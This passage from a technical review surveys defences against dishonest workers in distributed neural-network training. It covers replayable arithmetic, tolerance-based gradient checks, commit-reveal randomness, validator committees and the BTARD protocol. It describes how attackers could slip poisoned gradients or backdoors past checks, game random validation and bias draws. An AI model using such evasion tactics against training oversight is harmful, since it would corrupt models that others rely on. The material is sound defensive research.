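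4. If they agree on the inputs but not on the output, the referee repeats that one operation and sees who is right.

The trainers have to repeat less than 6% of the run, and the referee needs about 1% of the computing resources needed to run the model. The client gets the correct model if at least one trainer is honest, however many others lie. If they all lie, the client ends up with a wrong model, and if they all tell the same lie, no dispute arises. Arun and colleagues therefore want trainers who are unlikely to collude or share a fault, as trainers renting the same data centre might.

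Gupta and Vaidya's scheme needs f + 1 copies of a gradient to detect a false one and f more to identify which workers sent it. A referee makes the f additional copies unnecessary, so an honest majority is no longer required.

| Design | Byzantine share it tolerates | Copies of each gradient, with three liars | Who has to be honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRACO | below half of the workers | 7 | the server |
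| Gupta and Vaidya, every step checked | below half of the workers | 4, or 7 after a mismatch | the server |
| Gupta and Vaidya, 5% of steps checked | below half of the workers | about 1.15 on average | the server |
| Verde | all trainers but one | 4 | the referee and one trainer |

### Why two honest results differ

All three designs assume that honest workers get identical results from identical inputs. On real hardware they often don't, and a difference in the last digit changes the hash completely.

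Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, with a limited number of digits, and round after each operation. The result of a sum can therefore depend on the order of the additions. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in a 16-bit format whose largest number is 65,504. Adding 65,504, −65,504 and 1 from left to right gives 1. Adding −65,504 and 1 first gives −65,503, which is rounded to −65,504 because the format cannot represent it, and adding 65,504 then gives 0.

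A GPU divides a long sum among thousands of threads, and different models of GPU divide it differently, so the same calculation can give different results. The same short multiplication of two vectors gave 0 on an Nvidia L40S and 0.0020 on an A100. These differences accumulate during training. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) trained models on three types of GPU with the same software, data order and random seed, and the models grew steadily more different.

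### Making the results identical

Arun and colleagues wrote RepOps, a software library that fixes the order of the additions on every GPU. This leaves some of the hardware idle, and training a Llama model with a billion parameters took 67% longer on an A100 and 374% longer on the older T4. In early 2025 RepOps supported only 32-bit arithmetic and one GPU per trainer, so it did not yet cover the all-reduce step of data-parallel training.

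Srivastava and colleagues don't fix the order of operations but remove its effects by rounding. The trainer and the auditor both calculate with 64-bit numbers and round to 32 bits after each layer of the network. Their results usually differ only in the digits that rounding removes. Occasionally a value lies almost halfway between two 32-bit numbers, and one GPU rounds up while the other rounds down. The trainer therefore logs how it rounded, and the auditor copies the trainer's choice in close cases.

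With this method, the two sides obtained identical models on every pair of the three GPU types. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and auditing 1.3 to 1.7 times. For GPT-2, a language model with 117 million parameters, the log used about 20 megabytes per step, although the auditor needed only about 20 entries from it. Arun and colleagues object that the differences are not guaranteed to stay within the extra digits.

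Even exact replay leaves a dishonest trainer some freedom. A trainer who knows the auditor's GPU can choose the rounding direction in the close cases, and 20 such choices in a step allow about a million outcomes. All of these outcomes use the correct data and settings, and in the tests, rounding changed the model much less than shuffling the data did. Srivastava and colleagues conclude that a trainer could not plant a backdoor of its choice this way, but they say the question needs more study.

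Hawkeye leaves the trainer's software unchanged and gives the checker the work of reproducing results. Badash and colleagues worked out how Nvidia's matrix-multiplication units add and round, and wrote a program that reproduces the units' results bit for bit on an ordinary processor. The checker only has to know which GPU the trainer used. In tests with 4,096 by 4,096 matrices, the program matched every multiplication from three generations of GPU. It covers only matrix multiplication, so it suits a referee who has to repeat one operation better than an auditor who has to repeat a whole training run.

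Whole-number arithmetic would avoid the problem, because the order of additions would not affect the result. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), many cryptographic proof systems use it, but it changes the model's numerical behaviour.

### Accepting small differences

Alternatively, the checker can accept any result close enough to its own. The training software can then run at full speed on any hardware, but an attacker can alter a result by as much as the check allows.

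One way to set the margin is to calculate the largest possible rounding error. In *TAO*, Yao, Su and colleagues (2025) did this for each operation in a trained model answering queries. For language models, these theoretical limits were 100 to 1,000 times as large as the differences they measured between GPUs. Attackers who stayed within the theoretical limits changed the output of an eight-billion-parameter model in up to 2.4% of attempts. With limits based on the measured differences, no attack succeeded.

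In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) extended the measured limits to training. They ran the same training steps on ten types of GPU, recorded how far the gradients differed, and set the limits at three times the recorded differences. The trainer commits to its saved states, and a committee repeats randomly chosen stretches of training and compares gradients at the end of each. The limits apply to the whole distribution of differences over the coordinates, because a large change in a few coordinates could go unnoticed in a single total.

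Su and colleagues measured the remaining margin by letting an attacker add to each honest gradient a multiple λ of a second gradient, which pushes the model towards a chosen wrong answer. The attacker knew the limits and used the largest λ that would pass. They tested the attack on the 100 predictions easiest to change in the language model Qwen3-4B. Without any check, the attack changed 86 of them in 100 steps. Under OVIG, the largest λ was about one millionth, and the attack changed none.

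An older check, which measures the distance between the two sets of weights, allowed a λ about 100 times as large. It still stopped every attack on Qwen3-4B when the committee compared results after each step. When the committee compared them only every 2,000 steps, rounding differences between honest runs had more time to build up, so the limit had to be looser, and every attack succeeded. OVIG stopped every attack at both intervals.

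A margin of one millionth is far smaller than the shifts of 0.2 to 1.75 standard deviations that Baruch and colleagues hid in gradient noise. Even so, in 100 steps the attack closed about 0.0014% of the gap between the right answer and the wrong one for the median target. If the effect grew linearly, a million steps would close about 14% of the gap, which might be enough to change predictions where the gap is smallest. The test also covered only a small part of the model, with 25 million trainable parameters. Su and colleagues exclude attacks on the optimiser's stored state.

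Honest trainers failed the check in fewer than 0.5% of cases, even before the limits were tripled. When the committee repeated 5% of a run in stretches of 2,000 steps, the total computation rose by 14.3%.

Another drawback of measured limits is that they bring back the one-half bound. OVIG depends on a committee whose members repeat the calculation on their own GPUs and vote, so more than half of them must be honest. TAO needs a similar vote to apply its measured limits and can do without one only under the looser theoretical limits. The bound now applies to the committee's votes, and the share of dishonest trainers does not matter.

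### Trusted programs and cryptographic proofs

Special hardware can replace the committee. *Towards TEE-Certified DP*, a 2026 design, uses a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that the machine's owner cannot tamper with. The environment recomputes gradients at steps unpredictable to the GPU doing the training, and separately accounts for deviations within the tolerance. Users must then trust the chip's manufacturer instead of a majority.

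To reduce the overhead for large models, Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, hash a much smaller projection of the weights instead of all the weights. A change that leaves the projection intact has to alter many weights at once, which makes it easier to find when the system replays a randomly chosen update. With a commitment at every update, training a two-billion-parameter model across several GPUs took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. These figures are for a version that relies on a disguised program on the trainer's own machine, and Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer cannot forge the program's behaviour.

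A cryptographic proof of the whole calculation needs neither an honest trainer nor special hardware. The trainer produces a short proof that it followed the instructions, and anyone can check it quickly. However, Arun and colleagues estimate that producing the proof takes at least 10,000 times as much work as the calculation itself. A 2024 proof system took 22 minutes for one training step of a small image network on 16 pictures, while Srivastava and colleagues needed six seconds to train and audit a comparable step.

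## Why validators are chosen at random

A trusted server can choose which gradients to recompute, but a network without one has to leave this job to its workers. In each step, a few of them act as validators, recomputing other workers' gradients instead of computing new ones. Some validators will themselves be Byzantine, so the workers must choose who checks whom by a method whose outcome nobody can predict or influence.

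### Commit first, draw afterwards

Checks are useless if workers can predict them, as is also true of the checks by Gupta and Vaidya's server. If 100 workers were checked in rotation, five per step, a Byzantine worker could send a correct gradient in the one step out of 20 when it is checked and false gradients in the other 19. A random schedule has the same flaw if workers can compute it in advance, for example from a published seed.

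The order of events within a step matters for the same reason. In the protocol of Gorbunov and colleagues, each step runs as follows:

1. Every worker computes its gradient and broadcasts a hash of it.
2. The workers jointly draw a random number, which determines m validators and m workers to check.
3. Each validator recomputes the gradient of one worker and compares the result with the hash.

The draw must wait until every hash for the step has arrived. Otherwise, the 95 workers that escape a check in this step would know they were safe, as would any Byzantine worker whose validator was also Byzantine. The draw need not delay training, because the workers can run it in the background while they compute their next gradients.

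*VALID* (Bakshi, Ghasvarianjahromi and colleagues, 2024) uses the same order in a different test. After training, workers compare records of the messages they exchanged. To save bandwidth, they send a short hash of each record. The hash treats the record's entries ξ₁, ξ₂, … as the coefficients of a polynomial and evaluates it at a secret key s. Unlike with SHA-256, anyone who knows s can easily find different records with the same hash. Each worker therefore publishes its hashes before its key, and then all workers repeat the comparison with all the keys.

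### How many attacks a worker gets away with

Let n be the number of workers, δ the Byzantine share of them and m the number of validators. The draw picks any given worker for a check with probability m/n, and its validator is honest with probability of about 1 − δ. A Byzantine validator simply approves whatever its accomplice sent. The chance that an honest validator checks a given attack is therefore about

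p = (1 − δ) · m/n,

and a worker expects to make 1/p = n/((1 − δ)m) attacks before it is caught. With 100 workers, five validators and 40% of the workers Byzantine, p is 3% and the expected number of attacks is about 33. Half of all attackers last for 23 attacks or more, and one in ten lasts for 76. Attacking less often doesn't change these numbers. A worker that attacks in every tenth step survives ten times as long but still expects 33 attacks.

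In their convergence proof, Gorbunov and colleagues use m/n as a lower bound for p. This is slightly too high at the start of a run, when some validators are Byzantine, but the error is small because their theorem assumes that at most about a tenth of the workers are Byzantine. The factor 1 − δ appears because there is no trusted server. In Gupta and Vaidya's scheme, an honest server that checks 5% of steps catches a false gradient 5% of the time, compared with 3% here.

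The odds of catching an attacker improve as the network bans others, because the five validators chosen at each step have fewer workers to cover and are more likely to be honest. If all 40 Byzantine workers attack at every step and nobody replaces the workers that leave, the network needs roughly 70 steps to ban them all, and each attacker makes about 22 attacks on average.

Random checks work well against attacks that need hundreds of steps but poorly against attacks that need only a few. A single false gradient goes unchecked 97% of the time, and five in a row all go unchecked 86% of the time. The check also comes after the update, so a ban does not undo the damage. Near the end of a run, a ban is little deterrent. A worker that behaves well until the last ten steps and then attacks in all of them has a 74% chance of never being caught.

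More validators help only up to a point. If half of the 100 workers checked the other half in every step, at the cost of half the computation, a false gradient would still get through 70% of the time. The aggregation rule therefore has to limit what one attack can do. With CenteredClip and a clipping radius of τ, one worker can shift an iteration's result by at most τ/n. Multiplying this by the expected number of attacks gives a total shift of

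τ/n · n/((1 − δ)m) = τ/((1 − δ)m)

for each attacker, or τ/3 in the example. This total depends on neither the number of workers nor the length of the run. The plain mean sets no such limit.

### A random number that nobody controls

If a single worker drew the validators, it could rig the draw to protect its accomplices. The workers therefore need a random number that they can all trust, even though they do not trust each other.

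*Coin Flipping by Telephone* (Blum, 1981) solved this problem for two people. Alice and Bob have just divorced, live in different cities and want to toss a coin over the telephone to decide who gets the car. Alice picks a whole number x and sends Bob f(x), where the function f is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. Bob guesses whether x is odd or even. Alice then reveals x, and Bob checks that it gives the f(x) he received. Alice cannot change x after hearing the guess, and Bob cannot work out x before guessing. Because f(x) might still reveal whether x is odd, Blum's full version uses a function for which every output comes from two equally likely inputs, one odd and one even.

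The version for many workers that Gorbunov and colleagues use has three stages:

1. Worker i picks a random string of bits xᵢ and a second, long random string sᵢ. It broadcasts the hash of i, xᵢ and sᵢ together.
2. Once all hashes have arrived, every worker reveals its two strings, and the others check them against the hash.
3. Everyone combines the strings x₁, …, xₙ with the XOR operation, which makes each bit of the result 1 if an odd number of workers chose 1 for it, and 0 otherwise.

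The result is random as long as at least one worker is honest. That worker's random bit flips the result half the time, whatever the others chose, and they had to choose before seeing it.

The hash includes the long string sᵢ and the worker's number i to prevent two attacks. Without sᵢ, an attacker could hash every possible xᵢ until one matched, which for a single bit takes two attempts. Without i, an attacker could copy an honest worker's hash and later its strings. Two equal strings cancel out under XOR, so the copy would remove the honest worker's contribution from the result.

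All workers then feed the result into the same pseudorandom generator and get the same list of validators. Each worker broadcasts only three short values, however large the model is.

### Refusing to reveal

The last worker to reveal its string already knows everyone else's, so it can calculate the result first. If the result is unfavorable, it can withhold its string. Blum noticed this problem in a footnote, which says that Alice might lose the toss and claim that Bob never sent his guess. In Blum's protocol, Alice and Bob sign their messages, so a judge can force them to finish.

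Suppose the workers repeat the draw when someone fails to reveal, and there is no penalty for this. A Byzantine worker that has sent a false gradient faces a 3% chance of a check by an honest validator. If an accomplice can force one new draw, the attacker is checked only if both draws assign it an honest validator, and the chance falls to 0.09%. The expected number of attacks until one is checked rises from 33 to about 1,100.

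The blockchain Ethereum has the same weakness, but the gain from exploiting it is small. Ethereum uses random numbers to choose which participants may add the next blocks, and each participant's chance is proportional to the money it has deposited (its stake). It divides time into epochs of 32 slots, and the block in each slot contributes to the random number. According to *RANDAO Manipulation in the Presence of MEV* (2026), a participant that holds the last t slots of an epoch can choose among 2ᵗ random numbers by leaving some of those slots empty. Alpturer and Weinberg (2024), in *Optimal RANDAO Manipulation in Ethereum*, calculated the best strategy and found that a participant with 20% of the stake can obtain 20.68% of the slots. An attacker in a training network gains far more from a second draw, because checks are rare and it wants to avoid them altogether.

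No exchange of messages can remove the problem for two parties. Cleve (1986), in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips*, considers what each party would output if the other stopped responding at a given moment. These fallback outputs are independent before the first message and agree at the end, so at some point in between, one party learns enough about the outcome to gain by stopping. If honest parties always end up with the same bit, then in any protocol with r rounds, some strategy of quitting early biases the coin by at least 1/(8r + 2). With ten rounds, one side of the coin can be made to come up with a probability of at least 51.2% instead of 50%.

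The result extends to larger groups. Beimel, Omri and Orlov state in *Protocols for Multiparty Coin Toss With Dishonest Majority* that the bias is of order 1/r whenever at least half of the parties can be malicious. With an honest majority, there are protocols with negligible bias. For instance, each worker can split its secret string into shares from which any majority of the workers can reconstruct it, so a worker gains nothing by staying silent. The one-half bound therefore also applies to the random draw, though it has a separate proof and limits the adversary's share of the participants rather than of compute.

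A network can also penalize workers that withhold their values. Gorbunov and colleagues ban every worker that fails to reveal and repeat the draw without it. Attackers then lose one worker for each one they save, and Gorbunov and colleagues conclude that this eliminates the bias. A little bias remains, however. If all 40 Byzantine workers attack at once, a draw exposes 1.2 of them on average, but about one draw in ten exposes three or more. In those cases the attackers lose fewer workers on average if they sacrifice one to force a new draw. This lowers their average loss only slightly, from about 1.2 workers per step to 1.1. A bigger drawback is that the network can't distinguish a refusal from a lost connection, so it may ban honest workers too.

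*Commit-Reveal²* (Lee and Gee, 2025) requires a deposit from every participant and randomises the order in which participants reveal their secrets. Each participant hashes its secret twice. Revealing the inner hashes produces a first random number, which sets the order for revealing the secrets. An attacker can no longer just wait until everyone else has finished, but an attacker who controls 40% of the participants will still come last in about 40% of draws. Lee and Gee leave a formal security proof to future work.

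Other designs use a verifiable delay function so that participants gain nothing by withholding a contribution. This function takes a long time to compute, even with many machines, but its result is quick to check. The other participants can recover a missing contribution by running the slow calculation, while the last participant to reveal can't finish it in time to learn the outcome before deciding whether to reveal. *RANDGENER* (2023) adds rewards and penalties to such a protocol.

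The workers can also take their random numbers from an outside service. drand is a public network of independent nodes that jointly sign a message in every round, and the signature serves as the random number. Any t of the nodes can produce the signature, and according to Cloudflare's documentation, fewer than t can neither predict nor bias it. If f of N nodes are malicious, t must be greater than f so that the malicious nodes cannot compute future numbers in secret. It must also be at most N − f so that the honest nodes can produce the signature without them. Both conditions can hold only if f is less than half of N. A training network that uses such a service therefore relies on an honest majority of the service's nodes, rather than of its own workers, for the draw.

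### Accusations and votes

A random draw can select single validators or a whole committee, and the choice determines whether the checks themselves need an honest majority.

In the protocol of Gorbunov and colleagues, a validator cannot ban a worker on its own. When it accuses one, all the other workers recompute the disputed gradient and compare its hash with the one the accused worker broadcast. They ban the accused if the hashes differ and the accuser if they match. Honest workers all reach the same verdict independently, without a vote. Byzantine validators can waste the others' time with false accusations, but each false accusation gets the accuser banned, so 40 Byzantine workers can make at most 40.

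This works only if honest workers obtain identical gradients. Designs that tolerate rounding differences, such as OVIG, rely on a committee's vote instead. A committee with a Byzantine majority can approve false work and reject honest work.

A random committee can have a Byzantine majority even when the network does not. If 40% of a large network is Byzantine, a committee of 25 has about a 15% chance of a Byzantine majority, and a committee of 101 has about a 2% chance. The chance is slightly lower when the committee is a large part of the network, for example about 12% for 25 members out of 100. The table compares committees to single validators, again for 100 workers and five validators per step.

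| Byzantine share of workers | Expected attacks before a single honest validator catches a worker | Byzantine majority in a committee of 25 | Byzantine majority in a committee of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 29 | 1.7% | about 0.001% |
| 40% | 33 | 15% | 2% |
| 45% | 36 | 31% | 16% |
| 60% | 50 | 85% | 98% |

With single validators, checks become gradually less effective as the Byzantine share grows, with no threshold at one half, although other parts of the protocol still need an honest majority. Committees do have a threshold at one half, and it is sharper for larger committees.

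The risk also adds up over a run. If a network with 40% Byzantine workers draws a new committee of 101 for each of 100 decisions, the chance that at least one has a Byzantine majority is about 87%. Reducing the risk for a single decision to one in a million requires a committee of about 550 members, and every member has to repeat the calculation.

### Sampling workers for each round

Many training systems use only some of their workers in each round, because the others are offline or sending every gradient would take too long. The sampled workers are in effect a committee.

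Malinovsky, Richtárik and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once*, tested a network of 15 honest and five Byzantine workers from which the server sampled four in each round. Byzantine workers are a quarter of the network, but the probability that at least three of the four are Byzantine is

(10 · 15 + 5)/4,845 ≈ 3.2%,

or about one round in 31. In a further 22% of rounds they make up exactly half. The attackers followed the protocol in most rounds. Whenever they had a majority, they pushed the model back towards its starting point. Training a simple classifier this way got nowhere, although the server used a robust rule and all workers had the same data.

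One earlier method avoided the problem by sampling at least three times as many workers as there are Byzantine ones, which here would mean 15 of the 20. Malinovsky and colleagues instead limit the damage that a bad round can do. In most rounds, each sampled worker sends only the difference between its gradients at the new and the old model. The server shortens this difference to a length of at most

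λ = α · ‖x_new − x_old‖

and adds the aggregate of the shortened differences to its previous estimate of the gradient. If the loss is smooth, gradients can't change much over a short distance, so a suitable α leaves honest differences intact. Even if every sampled worker is Byzantine, the estimate moves by no more than a fixed multiple of the model's last step, and this limit shrinks as training settles down.

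With clipping, the same classifier converged to the exact solution. The method still depends on an honest majority across the whole network, because the server occasionally asks a larger group of workers for full gradients, and the Byzantine share of that group must stay within the aggregation rule's limit. With five Byzantine workers and a rule that tolerates 40%, the group needs at least 13 members. The proof covers one variance-reduction method. Malinovsky and colleagues also tested momentum, which suits neural networks better, and got encouraging results on handwritten digits, but they have no proof for it.

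A large enough sample is also unlikely ever to contain a Byzantine majority. *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* uses no server. In every round, each worker fetches the models of s random peers and combines them with its own using a robust rule. Workers choose which peers to fetch from, so attackers can't flood the network with messages. The attackers may even know the choices in advance, because random selection only has to limit how many of them are in each sample.

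All the samples have to be good, for every honest worker and in every round. For T rounds, b Byzantine workers out of n and h honest ones, the paper proves that this happens with probability at least P if s is at least

max{1/(1/2 − b/n)², 3n/b} · ln(4Th/(1 − P)),

rounded up, plus two. For 1,000 rounds, a probability of 99% and a Byzantine share of 20%, the formula gives 331 peers in a network of 10,000 workers and 400 in a network of a million. The required sample hardly grows with the network, but it grows quickly as the Byzantine share approaches one half. At 40%, each of the 10,000 workers would need 2,162 peers. In a network of 100 workers the formula asks for more peers than there are, even at 20%. It is a sufficient condition, however, and smaller samples may be safe. The experiments went up to a Byzantine share of 20%, and there the method was about as accurate as one in which every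 worker exchanges models with every other.

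## BTARD, a full protocol with random validators

Gorbunov and colleagues combined clipping, published hashes and random checks in BTARD (Byzantine-Tolerant All-Reduce), a protocol that works without a trusted server. Because the workers do the averaging themselves, BTARD must defend against false averages as well as false gradients.

All workers need access to the full training data. They also sign their broadcasts, and they ban any worker that signs two contradictory messages.

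### One training step

A step with n workers and m validators runs as follows:

1. Every worker derives its batch from a public seed, a hash of the last shared random number and the worker's own number. No worker can choose its batch, and everyone can work out everyone else's.
2. Each worker computes its gradient, cuts it into n slices and broadcasts a hash of each slice.
3. It sends the first slice to worker 1, the second to worker 2, and so on. The recipients compare the slices with the hashes.
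4. Each worker applies CenteredClip to the n slices it has received. It broadcasts a hash of the result and then sends the result to everyone.
5. The workers draw a new shared random number. It determines a random direction z, the m validators and the m workers they will check.
6. Every worker uses z to calculate a test number for each slice and broadcasts it. If the test numbers for a slice don't add up to zero, the worker that averaged the slice has cheated.
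7. The workers update the model. While the others compute their next gradients, each validator recomputes the last gradient of the worker assigned to it.

The test numbers work because of a property of CenteredClip. Its iterations stop at the point v where the clipped differences cancel:

Σᵢ (gᵢ − v) · min(1, τ/‖gᵢ − v‖) = 0.

In the seven-worker example with a clipping radius of τ = 0.5, this point is 0.8. The five honest workers contribute 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, which add up to 1, and the two attackers at −100 contribute −0.5 each, so the total is 0. If a dishonest aggregator returned 0.5 instead, the honest contributions would add up to 2.2 and the total would be 1.2.

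With real slices, each contribution is a vector that may have millions of entries. To add up these vectors, every worker would have to receive all n gradients in full, which is the traffic that all-reduce avoids. Each worker therefore sends only the inner product of its clipped difference with the random vector z. These inner products sum to zero if the vectors do, and otherwise have practically no chance of doing so because z is random. The aggregator must publish the hash of its result before anyone knows z. Otherwise it could choose an error at right angles to z, which the test would miss.

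A dishonest aggregator may have accomplices who report false test numbers that bring the total back to zero. The random checks can also expose this, because a validator that recomputes a worker's gradient can use it, along with the published average and z, to recompute that worker's test numbers. If the validator finds a false one, it can accuse the worker that sent it. The aggregator is also liable, because it held that worker's slice and should have reported the false number.

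All workers then recompute the gradient and ban whoever lied, as in the protocol's other disputes. Here they also ban anyone who covered up the lie. For the ban on false accusers, Gorbunov and colleagues cite the first law in the Code of Hammurabi, which prescribes death for anyone who makes an unproven accusation of murder.

The false average affects the model until a validator checks one of the accomplices, but an alarm limits how large the error can be. Each worker reports whether its own slice is more than a distance Δ_max from the published average. If more than half of the workers say it is, everyone repeats the aggregation and bans the cheats. With 200 honest workers computing gradients, the chance of a false alarm is provably no more than about 1.5% per step.

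### Removing a worker without proof

Some violations leave no evidence that other workers can check. A Byzantine worker might send nothing to one worker, or send it a slice that doesn't match the hash, while behaving correctly towards everyone else. The victim can't prove this by recomputing a gradient, because the hashed gradient may be correct.

BTARD therefore lets any worker remove any other worker without proof, on condition that it leaves as well. Honest workers use this rule only against workers that have broken the protocol, so every removal costs the Byzantine side at least one worker and the honest side at most one. If one of each leaves, the Byzantine share falls from δ to

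(δn − 1)/(n − 2),

which is less than δ whenever δ is below one half. With 40 Byzantine workers among 100, one such removal leaves 39 among 98, or 39.8%. With 60 among 100, it leaves 59 among 98, or 60.2%, and after 40 removals no honest workers remain.

A Byzantine worker might try to exploit the order of the messages to remove several honest workers at once. To prevent this, all workers collect the messages until the end of the step and process them in the same order, accusations first. Once a worker is removed, the others ignore any further message that involves it, so each Byzantine worker can remove at most one honest worker along with itself.

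If 40 of 100 workers are Byzantine, they could remove themselves and 40 honest workers this way, leaving 20 honest workers to continue training. The model would be safe, but the network would have lost two thirds of its honest computing power.

### Communication and computation

Each worker sends and receives about as much gradient data as in ordinary all-reduce, an amount proportional to the number of parameters d. It also broadcasts a few short values for each of the n slices. Every worker receives these values from all n workers, so its total traffic is of order d + n².

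The second term is usually small. Suppose each slice requires a 32-byte hash and two four-byte numbers per worker. With 100 workers, that is 400 kilobytes per step, while the gradient of a model with a billion parameters is 4 gigabytes. The hashes and numbers would reach 4 gigabytes only with 10,000 workers. These figures leave out the traffic from relaying broadcasts, which multiplies them by a constant.

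A naive version would have to wait for all workers several times per step. Gorbunov and colleagues reduce this to two waits, one before the workers exchange gradients and one in the background while they compute the next gradients. The protocol uses a single random number to pick both the test direction and the validators.

The extra computation consists of CenteredClip and the validators' checks. In a test with 16 workers, a training step took 28.6 seconds on average, most of it communication. Ten iterations of CenteredClip took 0.6 seconds on an ordinary processor and 0.06 seconds on a GPU. The checks take more computation, using one eighth of the computing power when two of 16 workers are validators.

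### Why the attacks run out

In BTARD, each attack risks a permanent ban, so the expected number of attacks is finite, whereas methods that rely on worker momentum have to withstand attackers for the whole run. With n workers and m validators, a Byzantine worker can make about n/m attacks before an honest validator catches it, if the Byzantine share is small. With 100 workers, nine of them Byzantine, and five validators, that is about 20 attacks per attacker and 180 in total, whether the run lasts 10,000 steps or a million.

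This makes a large difference to the convergence bound. Let ε be the target length of the gradient, where a smaller ε means a more accurate solution. For losses that need not be convex, Gorbunov and colleagues prove that the number of steps needed is at most of order

LΔ₀/ε² + LΔ₀σ²/(nε⁴) + n²δσ²/(mε²).

Here L measures how fast the gradient can change as the model's parameters change, and Δ₀ is the gap between the starting loss and a lower bound on the loss. The first term would remain even if the workers computed exact gradients. The second comes from gradient noise and shrinks as n grows, because averaging over more workers reduces the noise.

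The third term is the effect of the attacks. There are δn attackers, each makes about n/m attacks, and each attack can add a squared error of order σ². The product is n²δσ²/m. Adding validators reduces this term, but adding workers increases it if the number of validators and the Byzantine share stay the same, because there are then more attackers and each lasts longer.

The third term grows only with 1/ε², while the noise term grows with 1/ε⁴, so at high accuracy the noise term dominates and the bound is of the same order as for training without attackers. On a conference poster about BTARD, Gorbunov and colleagues add that the speed is also the same when there are few attackers. In the bound for worker momentum, the Byzantine term is of order δσ²/ε⁴. It grows as fast as the noise term, so it does not become negligible at high accuracy.

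The attacks can keep mattering until the required accuracy is very high. In the example with nine attackers among 100 workers, the third term falls below the second once ε² is less than LΔ₀/18,000, ignoring constants. The squared length of the gradient is at most 2LΔ₀ at the start of training, so from that maximum the length has to shrink by a factor of about 190 before the noise adds more steps than the attacks do.

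If the workers knew how many of them were attacking in each step, they could choose the best clipping radius, and the third term would be smaller by a factor of n. Gorbunov and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic. The proof for this case also has much larger constants, so in the stated bounds the knowledge helps only with more than about 280 workers.

The result depends on permanent bans. If a banned attacker could return immediately under a new name, the number of attacks would no longer be finite, so the protocol needs separate rules for admitting newcomers.

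### The proofs cover about one worker in ten

The description of BTARD assumes that fewer than half of the workers are Byzantine. The convergence theorems in the appendix have a stricter condition. The number of Byzantine workers b has to satisfy

b ≤ 0.1 · (n − m).

With 100 workers and five validators, this allows nine Byzantine workers. With 16 workers and one validator, it allows one.

A variant called BTARD-Clipped-SGD tolerates up to 0.15 · (n − m) Byzantine workers, or 14 among 100 with five validators. Gorbunov and colleagues designed it for the long-tailed gradient noise common in language tasks, which could set off the alarm too often. Each honest worker shortens any slice that exceeds a maximum length before sending it. The proof then holds even if the noise has infinite variance, but it covers only convex losses.

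The protocol in the theorems also differs from the one in the experiments. When the number of attackers is unknown, as it would be in practice, the proofs set the clipping radius to infinity, which turns CenteredClip into the plain mean. A finite radius would slightly distort the honest gradients at every step, even after the network had banned every attacker. The plain mean avoids this distortion but leaves only the alarm to limit what an attacker can do in one step.

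The alarm can do this because most workers are honest. If it isn't triggered, at least half of the workers have reported that their slices are close to the average. At most about a tenth of the workers are lying, so at least 40% are honest workers whose slices really are close, and the average can't be far from the true gradient. The same argument would work for a Byzantine share of 30% or 40%, with a weaker bound on the error, so this version may not need the limit of one tenth. In the version with a finite clipping radius, the limit comes from the proof for CenteredClip.

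### Where BTARD needs an honest majority

The impossibility proof behind the one-half bound doesn't apply to BTARD, because the workers hold the data and can find out which gradients are false. Several parts of the protocol still assume an honest majority, and the table shows what would happen to each if 60 of 100 workers were Byzantine.

| Part of the protocol | With 60 of 100 workers Byzantine | Could recomputation replace the honest majority? |
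|---|---|---|
| Clipping | Attackers can shift the average by any distance in a single step | Yes, if workers check every gradient before using it |
| Alarm for false averages | It never goes off if the attackers stay silent | Yes, any worker can repeat the aggregation |
| Removal without proof | Attackers can remove all honest workers | No |
| Random checks | An honest validator carries out about 40% of them | No majority needed |
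| Bans after an accusation | Honest workers still reach the correct verdict | It already does |

Bans need no majority because honest workers reach the same verdict without a vote, provided that broadcasts reach all of them and their hardware produces identical gradients. The 16 machines in the language-model experiment all had the same type of GPU. In a network with mixed hardware, rounding differences could lead honest workers to accuse each other and disagree about whom to ban.

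The random checks and the draw of validators don't need an honest majority either, as long as the network bans workers that refuse to reveal their random strings.

The alarm counts reports for convenience, since counting takes little compute. A network could instead repeat the aggregation whenever a single worker requested it, but attackers could then waste everyone's time. BTARD-Clipped-SGD avoids the need to count reports by using the maximum length of honest slices. If an honest worker's slice is more than twice that length from the average, the aggregator must have cheated. The worker can then remove the aggregator, but it loses its own place too. This removal rule still needs an honest majority.

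Clipping is harder to replace. A worker could check every gradient before the update, but it would then do the whole network's work itself, and sharing the training would save it no computation. Random checks catch attackers only after they have done some damage, and any version of BTARD that saves computation needs an honest majority to limit that damage.

It is also essential for removal without proof, because recomputing a gradient doesn't show whether one worker sent it to another. The network could replace this rule with one that requires the accused worker to broadcast the disputed slice, so that everyone could compare it with the hash. This would settle the dispute without a majority, but Byzantine workers could use false complaints to flood the network with data.

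### Image classification with 16 workers

Gorbunov and colleagues first tested BTARD by training ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, on the CIFAR-10 photographs. Seven of the 16 workers were Byzantine. They behaved honestly for 1,000 steps, then all attacked at every step until BTARD banned them. The attacks included reversing the sign of gradients and multiplying them by 1,000, sending large vectors in a common random direction, using false labels, sending gradients from 1,000 steps earlier, inner product manipulation and "A Little Is Enough".

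The BTARD experiments used two clipping radii. The larger, τ = 10, clipped almost no honest slices, and the smaller, τ = 1, clipped almost half. Without attackers, final accuracy was 0.1% higher than with ordinary all-reduce at τ = 10 and 0.6% lower at τ = 1. The coordinate-wise median failed to converge even without attackers.

With τ = 1, the model needed only one validator to recover from every attack except "A Little Is Enough", which required two. That attack's small distortions work well against strong clipping, because a small radius makes CenteredClip behave like the geometric median. The larger radius left the model more vulnerable to very large vectors. The other defences compared, including CenteredClip with a trusted server, failed against most of the attacks, but none of them could ban participants.

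The network usually banned all seven attackers within 150 steps. A simple calculation suggests it should take much less time. With one validator, the chance that the first check pairs an honest validator with an attacker is 7/16 · 9/15, or about 26%, so the first ban should take about four steps. The last attacker is one of ten remaining workers and should last ten steps on average. The expected times for all seven add up to about 37 steps, with a 99% chance of finishing within 80. This is consistent with the reported 150 steps, which is an upper limit for most runs and doesn't show how long a typical run took.

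Several variations gave similar or better results:

- When the attacks began at step 10,000, closer to the end of training, BTARD coped about as well as before.
- When the attackers struck only once every ten steps, they lasted about ten times as long but did less damage at the peak. One validator was enough against all attacks, with either radius.
- With three Byzantine workers instead of seven, the attacks were much weaker, and one validator was again enough.

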